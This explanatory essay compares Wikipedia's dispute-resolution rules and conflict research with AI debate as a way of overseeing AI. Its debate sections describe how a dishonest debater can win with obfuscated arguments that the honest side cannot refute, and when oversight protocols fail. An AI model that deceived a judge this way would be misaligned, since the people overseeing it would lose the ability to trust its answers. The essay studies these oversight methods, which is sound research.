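# What Disputes Among Wikipedia Editors Show About Using Debate to Oversee AI

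## How Wikipedia editors settle disputes and how AI debate works

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers, called editors, write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched its English edition in January 2001, and by 2024 it had more than 6.8 million articles. Almost anyone can change almost any article, so people who disagree about a subject end up rewriting the same page. Over 25 years, editors have created many rules and forums for settling these disagreements. Each language edition governs itself, so the English edition's procedures don't apply to every edition.

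AI debate is a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks the winner. Debate is one of the methods called scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as attempts to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

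Wikipedia's way of settling disputes and AI debate both rest on the hope that parties with opposed aims, arguing in front of others, will bring out the truth better than a single author or adviser would. Experiments with AI debaters go back only a few years, while Wikipedia has a quarter century of public arguments between people who wanted the same page to read differently. The questions are whether that conflict has made contested articles better or worse, which rules helped, and how much of this applies to AI debate and to other oversight methods with several parties.

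### A disputed sentence, from edit to talk page

Suppose that an editor, Ruth, adds a sentence to the article on the United Nations: the organization's aim is to keep the peace, but the world has seen 160 wars since its founding. She cites one source for the aim and another for the number of wars. A second editor, Karl, takes this for a jab at the UN. He reverts it, meaning that he undoes her edit, and puts in a version of his own: the aim is to keep the peace, and the world has seen only 160 wars since. (Ruth and Karl are invented. The two sentences are adapted from Wikipedia's no original research policy.)

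So far nothing has gone wrong. Editors expect a bold change to be reverted now and then, and they expect the two people to talk afterwards. An edit war begins if Ruth and Karl keep overriding each other instead. Wikipedia's page on edit warring sets a fixed limit, the three-revert rule, under which an editor must not make more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Partial reverts count, and so do reverts of different material. Consecutive edits with nobody else's in between count as one, and a person's reverts are added together across accounts. Administrators usually block a first offender for 24 hours after a fourth revert, and Karl would not normally avoid a block by waiting until the twenty-fifth hour to make it. Administrators (experienced editors with extra technical powers) can also block someone for edit warring well short of the limit. On heated pages, they or the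 Arbitration Committee may lower the limit to one revert or none.

Some reverts are exempt from the three-revert rule, including reverts of one's own edits, obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations, and badly sourced, contentious claims about living people. Editors can't defend other reverts by arguing that their edits were correct, so an administrator can apply the rule by counting reverts, without judging who is right about the disputed content.

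Editors next take the dispute to the talk page, a public page attached to each article where they argue about its content. According to Wikipedia's page on dispute resolution, they must have a real discussion there before almost any later step. Comments in edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each edit, are not enough. Editors should also discuss only the content, not each other's behavior.

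### What counts as an argument

Wikipedia's three core content policies limit what Ruth can appeal to on the talk page, so she cannot win there by showing that the UN has failed.

The first policy is the neutral point of view. Articles must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of what most editors or most of the public believe. When good sources of roughly equal standing contradict each other, the article describes both positions and attributes each to its holders. If nearly all good sources agree, the article may leave out the view of a tiny dissenting minority. Editors cannot agree among themselves to waive this policy.

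Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. If someone challenges the material, that editor must cite a published source that directly supports it and has a reputation for checking facts. Academic works, textbooks and established newspapers usually qualify, while blogs and other self-published material mostly do not. Surprising claims need several good sources. Good sourcing does not guarantee a sentence a place in the article, and editors who want to include a disputed sentence must win agreement for it.

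Ruth's sentence violates Wikipedia's ban on original research. Editors may not add facts or conclusions that no reliable source has published. This includes what Wikipedians call synthesis, which means combining claims from two sources to suggest a conclusion that neither contains. Reliable sources may support both halves of Ruth's sentence, but by joining them with "but" she implies a judgment of the UN that is her own. Karl uses "only" to imply the opposite judgment from the same facts. If a historian has published the argument that the wars show the UN's failure, Ruth can report it as that historian's argument and give it as much weight as the rest of the literature does.

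The process therefore tests whether reliable sources support a claim, and only indirectly whether the claim is true. In a comment preserved in an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, Wales advised contributors to write about what people believe "rather than what is so". He also wanted nearly all articles to leave out the views of an extremely small minority, even if an editor could prove them. The verifiability policy once described its threshold as "verifiability, not truth", and it still keeps out true statements that nobody has published. Some Wikipedians think that outsiders make too much of the slogan. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false*, which gives some editors' opinion and does not have the standing of policy, argues that truth matters a great deal on the site and that editors should keep out known falsehoods even when they can find a source for them.

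### Outside opinions and the closer

If Ruth and Karl cannot agree, they can bring in other people. Two editors in a small dispute can ask for a third opinion, which is an informal view from one outsider. They can also go to a noticeboard for a particular policy, such as original research, where editors who know the policy well say how they interpret it. On the dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteers guide the parties toward a compromise. Taking part is voluntary, but the others can reach a decision without the person who stays away.

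To hear from more editors, Ruth can open a request for comment, which formally invites the rest of the community to join the discussion. Wikipedia's guide to dispute resolution requests recommends this for simple questions on which someone has already made a concise proposal. A bot alerts editors who have signed up for such requests, and they come to the talk page to support or oppose the proposal and give reasons. The discussion has no fixed length, but according to Wikipedia's closure requests page, it usually runs for at least seven days and is ready to close after 30. If the outcome is not obvious by then, an uninvolved editor, called the closer, reads the discussion and states its result.

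Wikipedia's essay *Advice on closing discussions* explains how a closer should do this. She should describe what the participants have decided without adding a decision of her own; Wikipedians call a closure that breaks this rule a "supervote". Rather than just counting votes, she should weigh each argument, mainly by how well it rests on policy, and disregard arguments that misread the policy or miss the question. Comments that only repeat an earlier editor's point carry little weight. The number of editors on each side matters most where a policy needs interpretation. As a very rough guide, discussions that end in "no consensus" have between 30 and 70 percent of participants on one side, and the strength of the arguments matters more toward the edges of that range.

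Suppose eleven editors support Ruth's sentence and six oppose it. If most of the eleven write that the UN has obviously failed, and the six point out that no source connects the wars with the UN's record, a closer could properly rule against the majority. The losing side can ask the community to review the closure. For the most contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, usually of three administrators.

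### When behavior becomes the problem

The administrators' noticeboards are for disputes over conduct, not content, so if Karl insults Ruth, or keeps reverting while the request for comment is open, she can report him there. An administrator who has taken part in the quarrel should normally leave the matter to an uninvolved colleague, who can block the offender or protect the page, which means restricting who may edit it. Wikipedia has several levels of protection, four of which matter for articles in dispute.

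| Level | Who can edit | Use in disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Pending changes | Everyone, but most readers do not see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them | None in genuine disagreements over content |
| Semi-protection | Accounts with at least 10 edits, 4 days after their first edit | Edit wars in which every party is new or unregistered |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits | Disruption that semi-protection has failed to stop, and certain contentious topics |
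| Full protection | Administrators only | Edit wars among established editors |

Administrators use the lower levels of protection with restraint because these block newcomers but let established editors keep editing, and administrators are not supposed to give one side of a legitimate disagreement that advantage. Topics on which the Arbitration Committee has imposed an experience requirement are an exception. Full protection stops both sides from editing. The administrator may freeze the current page or restore a version from before the edit war. Until the protection ends, editors propose changes on the talk page, and administrators make only those that are uncontroversial or have clear consensus.

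The last step is the Arbitration Committee. Wales settled all the major disputes himself until late 2003, when he handed them to two new committees, one for mediation and one for arbitration, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2012). The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that had 15 members in late 2025, takes cases that other steps have failed to resolve. Its rulings are binding and can go as far as a total ban from editing. It rules on conduct, not content, so it could ban Karl or place the article under a one-revert rule, but it would not decide whether "but", "only" or neither belongs in the sentence. Nobody on Wikipedia has the final say on content, and a later discussion can reopen almost anything, apart from rare cases where the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, intervenes over matters such as libel and copyright.

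### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, somebody does have the final say. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 while at the AI company OpenAI. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, begins by describing a difficulty in training AI systems. For some tasks, such as labeling an image, a person can show the system what to do and the system can imitate them. For others, such as a robot's backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognize success. For still others, the person cannot recognize success either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might any criticism of that. In debate, the systems continue the exchange until the remaining disagreement is one that the person can judge.

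"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to the board game Go. A novice shown a single move by a champion program can't tell whether it is good. But if the program plays the rest of the game against a copy of itself, the novice can read the final score.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) stated the goal more narrowly. He wanted a method for getting language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, reliably enough that people can trust any answer they get.

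In the basic version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner based on an instruction, such as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would declare him the winner. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they see no way to change the judge's mind with another statement. The judge's confidence is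 not a good signal to stop, since the judge might have felt sure after hearing about Bali and just as sure of the opposite after hearing about the passport. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but it lets the judge follow only one line of argument instead of every point and counterpoint about every possible destination.

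These debates are mainly used for training. Copies of a model argue against each other repeatedly, and the verdicts shape how the model behaves. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. Because human time is limited, another model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the training debates. If a question is about something too large for the judge to read, such as a long document, the debaters can reveal small pieces of it. A judge who never sees a coin can't settle a debate about how it landed, so the debaters must be unable to fake what they reveal.

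The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim partly with an analogy from computational complexity theory, and they leave it to experiments to test whether it holds in any particular setting. Five years later, Bowman described a somewhat different set-up. The judge chooses between two answers, the debaters have some advantage over the judge in information or skill, and the judge should be able to check the evidence they present. If neither debater makes a compelling case, the judge can decline to side confidently with either.

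To find out whether having an opponent helps the judge, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge has expert help in both, but only debate gives anyone a motive to expose a bad argument. Researchers measure how often the judge gets the answer right and how this changes as the AI grows more persuasive. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, another research talk, says that under any method of scalable oversight, one would want the judge to get better at finding the truth as the AI gets better at winning.

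### Four kinds of better

Whether an argument has improved an article depends on what one measures. An article is accurate if its statements are true. It is neutral, in Wikipedia's sense, if it gives each view the weight that reliable sources give it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing important, and stable if its text has stopped changing. Researchers and editors often combine completeness, referencing and organization into a single grade for "quality".

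An article can have some of these qualities and lack others. Ruth's sentence can be accurate in both halves and still slanted, and so can Karl's. An article that faithfully reports the settled opinion of a field satisfies the neutrality policy even if that opinion later turns out to be wrong and a lone dissenter right. A three-line article on a medicine might state its approved use correctly and stay unchanged for years without mentioning the side effects. A fully protected page is about as stable as a page can be, but the administrator may have frozen it with an error in place, and under Wikipedia's protection policy the freeze is not an endorsement of the text.

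Experiments on AI debate mostly measure accuracy by checking the judge's verdict against an answer the experimenters already know. Evidence about the accuracy of Wikipedia articles is therefore fairly directly relevant to debate. If conflict among editors makes an article more balanced, fuller or calmer, a further argument is needed to show that debate helps a judge pick the right answer more often.

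## Formal models of when opposed advocates reveal the truth

Economists studied advocates long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who care only about what she decides. In their model, these people may keep quiet or speak vaguely, but they cannot lie, because she can check whatever they show her.

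Sometimes one informant is enough to reveal the truth. Suppose a seller knows his product's grade, from 1 to 10, and can prove it, and the buyer assumes the worst if he stays silent. A seller with a 10 will prove it. Silence then means a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 also proves his grade, and so on down the scale until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain. The buyer doesn't need a second seller, but she has to know what this one wants and what he could have proved.

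A less shrewd buyer can rely on competition if the parties' interests are opposed enough. This requires that whenever she is about to decide wrongly, someone prefers the right decision and can prove it is right. Two people who want to push a decision in opposite directions meet this condition, since any mistake hurts one of them. She can then go by the evidence without guessing at motives.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules and the rule that AI debaters cannot fake what they reveal are roughly equivalent to the ban on lying. The assumption that both sides already hold all the relevant evidence is much less realistic, because someone usually has to find it.

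### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, examined the search for evidence. In a simple version of their model, evidence may exist for policy A, for policy B, for both or for neither. The right decision is A if evidence exists only for A, B if it exists only for B, and the status quo otherwise. Looking for either kind of evidence takes an investigator some effort and succeeds with probability *x*. The employer sees the decision but not the effort, so pay can depend only on the decision.

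It is hard to design a bonus that makes a neutral investigator search for both kinds of evidence. If he finds both, they cancel out and the status quo stands, as it would if he hadn't searched at all. A bonus for the status quo would therefore reward him for doing nothing. A bonus for any change gives him a reason to stop after one successful search, because finding the other kind would cancel the first. If *x*, the chance that a search succeeds, is 0.4, one search leads to a change 40 percent of the time and two searches 48 percent. Because the second search adds only 8 points, he will do it only if the bonus is at least 12.5 times the cost of a search. Once *x* reaches 0.5, no bonus for change will get him to do both.

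The employer could instead hire two advocates and pay each one a bonus only if her own policy wins. If both search, each wins 24 percent of the time, and an advocate who does not search never wins. A bonus of about 4.2 times the cost of a search is therefore enough to get each advocate to search. On average, the two advocates together cost the employer a third of what the neutral investigator would.

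An advocate has no reason to volunteer evidence against her own side, so the judge depends on the opponent to find it. In this version of the model, both advocates are equally good at searching, but real advocates often are not.

Ruth and Karl, the invented editors who disagreed about the United Nations, can illustrate this. Ruth looks for historians who count the wars since 1945 as the UN's failure, and Karl looks for historians who credit the UN with preventing more wars. Suppose that each kind of source exists in half of all such disputes, independently of the other. The article should lean Ruth's way if only her kind exists, Karl's way if only his does, and neither way if both kinds exist or neither does. The closer bases her decision on the sources they show her.

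Suppose Ruth finds an existing source with probability *a* and Karl with probability *b*. If only Ruth's kind exists, the article is wrong with probability 1 − *a*. If only Karl's exists, it is wrong with probability 1 − *b*. If both exist, it is wrong when only one of the two editors finds a source, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). If neither exists, it is always right. The four cases are equally likely, so the overall chance of error is (1 − *ab*)/2.

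| Ruth's chance of finding a source | Karl's chance | Article wrong | Wrong in Ruth's favor | Wrong in Karl's favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 32% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 34% | 27% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The two chances add up to the same total in every row, so the extra error comes only from the gap between them. It grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the extra error from 2 points to 8. The errors become one-sided even faster than they become more frequent. When the two chances are equal, the errors cancel out over many articles, but in the last row they all favor Ruth.

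Knowing exactly how mismatched Ruth and Karl were would not help the closer decide better in this example, but it could if sources were more common. If each kind of source existed in nine disputes out of ten, and she knew that Karl rarely finds his, she should assume that a source answering Ruth's probably exists. Milgrom and Roberts required the same shrewdness of a buyer facing one seller, but an uninvolved closer will seldom know enough to exercise it.

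### Why a weak judge might be enough

In AI debate, the judge may also be unable to understand the evidence. Irving and colleagues addressed this with an argument from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

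On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser hands it a proposed solution to check, it can answer those in NP, such as whether a large sudoku can be completed. A reply from an opponent takes it further, and so does a reply to the reply. Alice wins a debate on question *q* if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob answers, she has a further statement, and so on, that leaves the judge *H* convinced:

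∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of statements is allowed to grow polynomially with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, 95 of them below 500 and 73 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 170. She must also say how many are in each half, and because her two counts have to add up to 170, at least one must be false. Bob points to a half she got wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each step and then whether that last number is prime. The same method would take about 1,000 rounds for primes of up to 300 digits, which are too numerous for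 anyone to list.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole transcript. For any question that debate can settle in this setting, the number of places the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

But to know which half is false, Bob has to count the primes himself, while Alice only has to make up a number. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie therefore depends on an honest debater being able to find the flaw and the judge recognizing it when the debater points it out.

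Irving and colleagues did not expect any practical system to reach all of PSPACE. They also warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, which is one reason to train a model against copies of itself. The judge can also fail, because Bob's reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

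### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original proposal, reported that the trouble with finding flaws also arose in practice. When they had people debate physics problems, the dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains obfuscation with an example from number theory. Take a number that is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not prime, but the test does not give them its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the candidate factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of the ten contains a factor. One of these statements is false.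 Bob would have to factor the number to know which one, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks the wrong range, Alice's statement about it is true and he loses. If he picks the right one, she divides it into ten again. Over six rounds, Bob would catch her by guessing only once in a million debates.

The judge can't just side with whoever says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say this about a long and correct argument. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, almost every step that the judge checks will turn out to be right.

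One reply is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If there is a flaw, Bob can always find it, because each step is small enough for him to assess. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument gets.

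The protocol can also handle judgments on which people differ. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study as badly flawed. She must predict what share of human raters would agree with leaving it out, say three quarters. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. For this to work, small errors in many such predictions must not add up to a large change in the conclusion. The more sensitive the conclusion is to these errors, the more human judgments the judge needs.

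A harder condition to meet is that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of this work, points out that an AI may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in relatively few steps, while an argument that a person could check would be far too long for it to write. The original kind of debate was attractive because the debaters could skip most of the argument and focus on the disputed part.

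Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, also narrows the dispute to smaller and smaller claims, but it changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach one that the human judge can decide. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction in which Bob's estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next, and the stakes rise each round.

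If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice, who doesn't know either, will usually pick a true one, on which he is off by only 10 points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about one point. Bob can therefore have a vague but justified doubt without losing, which he couldn't in the earlier kind of debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for this protocol. First, if Alice always gives false answers, then however she argues, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score close to zero or below and needs only moderately more computation than hers. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. Second, an honest Alice can get a positive score whatever Bob does, if she can answer all her own subclaims and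 her argument is stable.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion wrong. The first preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found the mistake and fixed it in a version from July 2026.

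If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects them. This errs on the side of safety, but it throws out some correct answers. Barnes thought this left the main difficulty unsolved. In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plainer account of the protocol, she wrote that the aim had always been to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the original examples.

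In the same discussion, Irving said that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because Bob must be able to know what she knows. He also agreed that systematic human bias could break it. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the true answers, which the debate is meant to discover. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

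### Editors competing for space on a page

Wikipedia editors mostly fight over a page without any judge to pick a winner. Anand, Arazy and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Competitive Editing in Wikipedia*, modeled this as a game between the contributors to an article and the community that governs them. Each contributor wants to own as much of the text as possible, on the theory that people use their text to promote their views. With *xᵢ* for the amount of text that contributor *i* adds, her payoff is

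uᵢ = xᵢ / Σxⱼ − (Lβᵢ + t)xᵢ − fᵢ

The first term is her share of the article, and the rest represent her effort. Here *βᵢ* is the average size of her edits, a proxy for how laborious her way of editing is, *L* converts size into effort, *t* is the work of complying with the neutrality rules, and *fᵢ* is a fixed amount of effort for things like committee work. The community moves first by choosing *t*. It wants ownership to be spread as evenly as possible. Anand and colleagues measure this evenness by entropy and treat it as neutrality.

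In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only her own contribution, each person's share depends on how her cost per unit of text, *kᵢ* = Lβᵢ + t, compares with everyone else's:

cᵢ = 1 − (N − 1)kᵢ / Σkⱼ

In the model, three contributors with costs of 4, 5 and 6 end up with 47, 33 and 20 percent of the article. If the community adds 15 to everyone's costs through stricter enforcement, the shares move to 37, 33 and 30 percent, but the contributors write three quarters less text in total. Perfectly equal shares would require infinitely strict enforcement, and then nobody would write anything. Anand and colleagues therefore cap enforcement.

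They compared the predicted shares with the history of 864 articles edited by about 220,000 contributors between 2001 and 2012. They counted a sentence as belonging to the contributor who added it until others had changed more than half of it. From an article's second year onward, predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.87. People who typically made large edits lost share to people who typically made small ones.

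The fit is less impressive than it looks. The formula holds only if every contributor finds it worthwhile to take part. With a hundred contributors, half with a cost of 1 and half with a cost of 3, it gives each of the fifty lower-cost contributors about half of the article, which is impossible. A high correlation can hide this error because correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions. It is therefore safer to conclude only that low-cost editors tend to keep more text, and not that, on busy articles, the editors who keep any are exactly those with below-average edit sizes. Vandalism might also contribute to the pattern, since a vandal who pastes in a page of nonsense makes a large edit and ends up owning none of the article. The study also did not test the prediction that enforcing neutrality too strictly stops people from writing, because it had no measure of how strictly the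 community enforced it.

The payoffs don't depend on whether the text is true or fair. Ten people with the same opinion could share ownership of an article evenly, and one careful author could write a balanced article alone. Anand and colleagues defend their measure by reporting that articles with more evenly spread ownership had higher quality grades from an automated rating tool, with a correlation of 0.82. In a separate set of 96 articles rated by librarians and students, the correlation was 0.78. Both ratings combine several aspects of quality, so they cannot show that evenly owned articles are more neutral or more accurate.

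## How conflict on Wikipedia is measured and how it unfolds

Anand and colleagues measured who ended up owning an article's text, which doesn't show how much editors fought over it. Most researchers find fights by looking for reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so a program can compute a short fingerprint of each one and search for matches. If version 12 is identical to version 10, then version 12 undid the edit that produced version 11.

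A revert on its own is weak evidence of a dispute, because editors also revert vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other at some point. This greatly reduces the number of reverts counted for a calm article such as the one on Benjamin Franklin, but changes it little for the article on Israel and the apartheid analogy.

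### The controversy measure

Their measure of how contested an article is, called *M*, is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Here *Nᵈ* and *Nʳ* are the numbers of edits that the reverted editor and the reverting editor have made to the article. The sum adds the smaller number for each pair of editors who reverted each other, leaving out the pair with the largest value. *E* is the number of editors who have taken part in a mutual revert on the article.

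Suppose that three pairs have reverted each other on the article about the United Nations.

| Pair | Edits to the article | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Karl | 300 and 200 | 200 |
| Ruth and Lena | 300 and 80 | 80 |
| Karl and a vandal | 200 and 2 | 2 |

The sum without the pair of Ruth and Karl is 82, and four people are involved, so *M* is 4 × 82, or 328. Without the vandal, *M* would be 3 × 80, or 240. If Karl's opponent in the last row were a veteran with 180 edits, *M* would be 4 × 260, or 1,040. Vandals score low because administrators usually block them before they have made many edits, while two veterans can score high only if both have put a lot of work into the article.

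Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the definition of *E* varies. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the total number of editors involved in the article. If 50 people had edited the UN article, that definition would raise its score from 328 to 4,100.

*M* also excludes the kind of conflict that most resembles AI debate, a dispute between two editors. If Ruth and Karl are the only two editors reverting each other, their pair is left out and the article scores zero, however long they continue. Yasseri and colleagues designed the measure this way so that a personal feud would not make an article look like a wider controversy.

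To check the measure, the researchers asked four people to classify 60 articles, half with an *M* of about 50 and half with about 2,500. The judges looked for signs of conflict such as rants, sarcasm, talk of bans, and editors who had started calling each other "Mr." The correlation between *M* and the judges' classifications was 0.80, slightly lower than the correlation among the judges themselves. The test left out articles with scores in between, which are presumably harder to classify.

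### Few wars, and three courses they take

English Wikipedia had 3.2 million articles in January 2010. Yasseri and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 1,000 characters or fewer than 100 edits, which they considered free of conflict. Of the remaining 230,000 or so, 84,000 had a score above zero, about 12,000 scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. They set the threshold for serious conflict at 1,000, so fewer than one in 250 of all English Wikipedia articles qualified.

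Religion and politics supply many of the most contested articles. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) ranks George W. Bush, anarchism and Muhammad as the most contested articles in English, followed by a list of professional wrestling personnel. The articles on Jesus and homeopathy were among the 100 most contested in each of the English, German, French and Spanish editions. Spanish Wikipedia also had fierce disputes about football clubs.

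Because *M* practically never falls, a graph of it against the number of edits shows when an article was at war and when it was at peace. Yasseri and colleagues distinguished three courses:

- **Consensus.** The score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The article on the Muhammad cartoons published by the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* went this way.
- **A sequence of temporary consensuses.** The score climbs in steps, as on the article about Iran. In 44 articles chosen because outside events did not seem to drive the conflict, about 1,300 edits passed on average between one war and the next.
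- **Unending war.** The score keeps climbing without even a short break, as it did for anarchism and Barack Obama.

Most articles above the threshold followed the first or the last course. Consensus became rarer as *M* rose, and Yasseri and colleagues suggested that there was hope of reaching it as long as *M* stayed below a million. This pattern is partly an effect of the measure, since an edit war that never ends will accumulate a high score.

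"Consensus" here means only that the mutual reverts stopped. Yasseri and colleagues read talk pages and got the impression that debates were rarely settled on the merits, and more often ended because outsiders intervened, editors became exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbered the other.

Edits to nearly all articles come in bursts separated by long silences. Overall burstiness is almost unrelated to controversy (its correlation with *M* is 0.05), but bursts of mutual reverts are much more typical of contested articles. Yasseri and colleagues also compared 20 highly contested articles with 20 peaceful ones that had the same average gap between edits, about ten hours. They shuffled the order of the gaps to simulate the timing if each edit were independent of the last. This made little difference for the peaceful articles. The contested articles had many more long runs of rapid edits than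 their shuffled versions, which suggests that edits there provoke further edits. News can also set off a run of edits, as Michael Jackson's death did on his article.

A few editors do most of the fighting. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of *M* over long periods. Their share fell below half only in contested articles with more than about 10,000 edits, and it was smallest in the unending wars, where new editors kept joining the dispute.

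### A model of editors who change the article and are changed by it

Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012), in *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, built a simulation in which this arrival of new editors can keep a war going. Every editor has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article has a position on the same scale. Editors talk in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than 0.2 they meet halfway, and otherwise they ignore each other. They also take random turns at the article. With *x* for the editor's opinion, *A* for the article's position, *ε* for how much difference the editor tolerates and *μ* for the size of the step, the rules are:

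- If |x − A| > ε, the editor changes the article: A → A + μ(x − A).
- Otherwise, the article changes the editor: x → x + μ(A − x).

Suppose the tolerance is 0.15 and the step is 0.7. Karl, whose opinion is at 0.9, finds an article at 0.5 and moves it to 0.78. The article is now within his tolerance, so if he gets another turn before anyone else edits it, having had his way makes him more moderate, and his own opinion moves to about 0.82.

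In the model, editors who only talk typically end up in one large mainstream group and two small extreme groups that no longer listen to each other. If they also edit a shared article, a fixed set of editors always reaches consensus eventually. With small steps, this can take an astronomically long time, during which the extremists constantly attack a mainstream article. With medium steps, the article swings back and forth until everybody settles near one of the extremes. With large steps and more tolerance, the extremists soon drift toward the middle. The editors reach agreement even though nothing in the model represents evidence or truth, and the article they agree on is sometimes lopsided.

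Real editors come and go, so Török and colleagues then let newcomers with random opinions replace existing editors. Unless editors are very tolerant, a newcomer who cannot accept the current article will eventually arrive. The article is still usually at peace if the group can settle each conflict before the next such newcomer arrives. Above a certain rate of arrival, the conflicts overlap and become a permanent war. The outcome depends on how many newcomers arrive in a given time, not on what fraction of the group they make up.

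With four newcomers per round, lowering the tolerance from 0.47 to 0.46 and then to 0.44 produced all three patterns of conflict seen on Wikipedia. This is modest support for the model, because the curves match only in general shape and many other models could produce a curve that levels off, a staircase and a steady climb. Iñiguez and colleagues also matched the lengths of peaceful periods on selected articles, but they tuned the model's parameters to do it.

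*Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (DeDeo, 2015), a study of 62 of the most heavily edited articles, is harder to reconcile with the model. It reduced each article's history to a sequence of reverts and other edits, and fitted a statistical model that infers hidden states from it. The articles alternated between two states, one with about 2.5 times as many reverts as the other, and stayed in each for 190 days on average. The article on George W. Bush switched only 16 times in more than 45,000 edits.

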